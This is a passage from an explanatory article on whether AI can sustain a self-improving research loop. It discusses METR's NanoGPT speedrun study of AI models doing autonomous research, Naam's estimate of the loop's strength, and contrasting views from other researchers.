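The speed-up test that Cunningham and colleagues cite measured autonomous research more directly, and METR published a full account of it in July. The test is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

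METR first estimated the cost of an improvement made by people. Two leading contributors said six of their records had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model also estimated the work behind each record from the code. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR got about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

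The cost of cutting training time by a further 1% stayed surprisingly stable as the time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. If this were true of all research, improvements would not be getting harder to find. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its figures for hours worked were very uncertain. Many of the ideas also came from outside research whose cost METR did not count.

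METR then gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each model worked alone for up to five days, with 32 H100s for experiments and up to $10,000 to cover the chips and the model's running costs. METR repeated the timings afterwards, because chance variation can look like progress.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
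| Confirmed speed-up | About 1% | About 1.5% |
| Spending at which people become the better buy | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Same, if people need only $1,000 for each 1% | $160 | $120 |
| Same, if people need $10,000 for each 1% | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR calls the spending in the second row the "expenditure horizon", the amount above which people produce a larger speed-up than the AI for the same money. The figures imply that GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.92% after spending $2,300 and would have gained only about 0.94% by $9,400, so it had nearly stopped finding improvements. The two oldest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that survived the repeated timings.

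The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were worth adopting, but those ideas accounted for only about 50% to 60% of the speed-up. Most of the ideas were small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 also found a better way to load the training data, which the maintainer admired.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most AI runs. People had spent far less on chips, and one contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. The agents had plenty of chips, so more experiment compute would probably not have helped them much. Davidson and other researchers worry about a different situation, in which excellent AI researchers have too few chips.

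METR considers its setup inefficient and expects a better one to make the same improvements cheaper without greatly increasing the agents' maximum speed-up. The study is good evidence that the models tested could not sustain this kind of research alone. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people working with AI. The task also had a clear score, and each run took less than two minutes. By contrast, testing a change to a leading model can cost millions of dollars, and the score may not show whether the model has become more useful.

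### Naam's estimate of the loop

In September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, Naam estimated that even if AI could do all the research, the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate depends on diminishing returns at each stage. A more capable AI speeds up research by less than its gain in capability, and each further gain from research requires more compute and money than the last.

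The estimate can be expressed as k, the number that describes a nuclear chain reaction. A loop with a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength would have a k of 0.1 to 0.2. An initial gain of 100 units would lead to another 10 to 20, then another 1 to 4, and so on, for a total of about 111 to 125. AI would speed up progress somewhat, but people and new hardware would still have to supply most of it.

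Other estimates put the loop much closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found a 9% gain in research productivity where 15% was needed, about 1.7 times as much. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency was just above the threshold. Small changes in the assumed returns can move a model across the threshold, so Naam's factor of 5 to 10 is better read as a result of his assumptions than as a measurement.

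One of his reasons also looks weaker after METR's report. He had argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This does not refute his main claim, because AI assistance could raise the pace once, as better software tools have done before, and the pace could then level off.

Garicano and Imas reached a conclusion close to Naam's using a different approach. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their finding that progress had accelerated but each unit of it required more resources. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

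In October, Naam also argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents can solve many problems sooner but bring rapidly shrinking gains on harder ones. If so, the millions of AI researchers that a company could run on its chips might add much less than the growth models assume. He accepts that there is little experimental data on this and that better methods of dividing the work could change the result.

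The writer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam about what to expect next. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields, persistence and wide knowledge can turn up simple ideas that people have missed. In mathematics, AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. Pachocki makes a similar comparison and thinks that AI could produce many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, though he notes that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A promising change to pre-training may still need a large, expensive run before anyone knows whether it works, whereas a computer can check a finished proof with little computation.

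Anthropic's index could help decide between these views during 2027. If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, progress should settle at roughly twice the old pace, unless the company greatly increases its spending. If the loop is close to sustaining itself, the pace should keep rising even while training compute grows at its usual rate.
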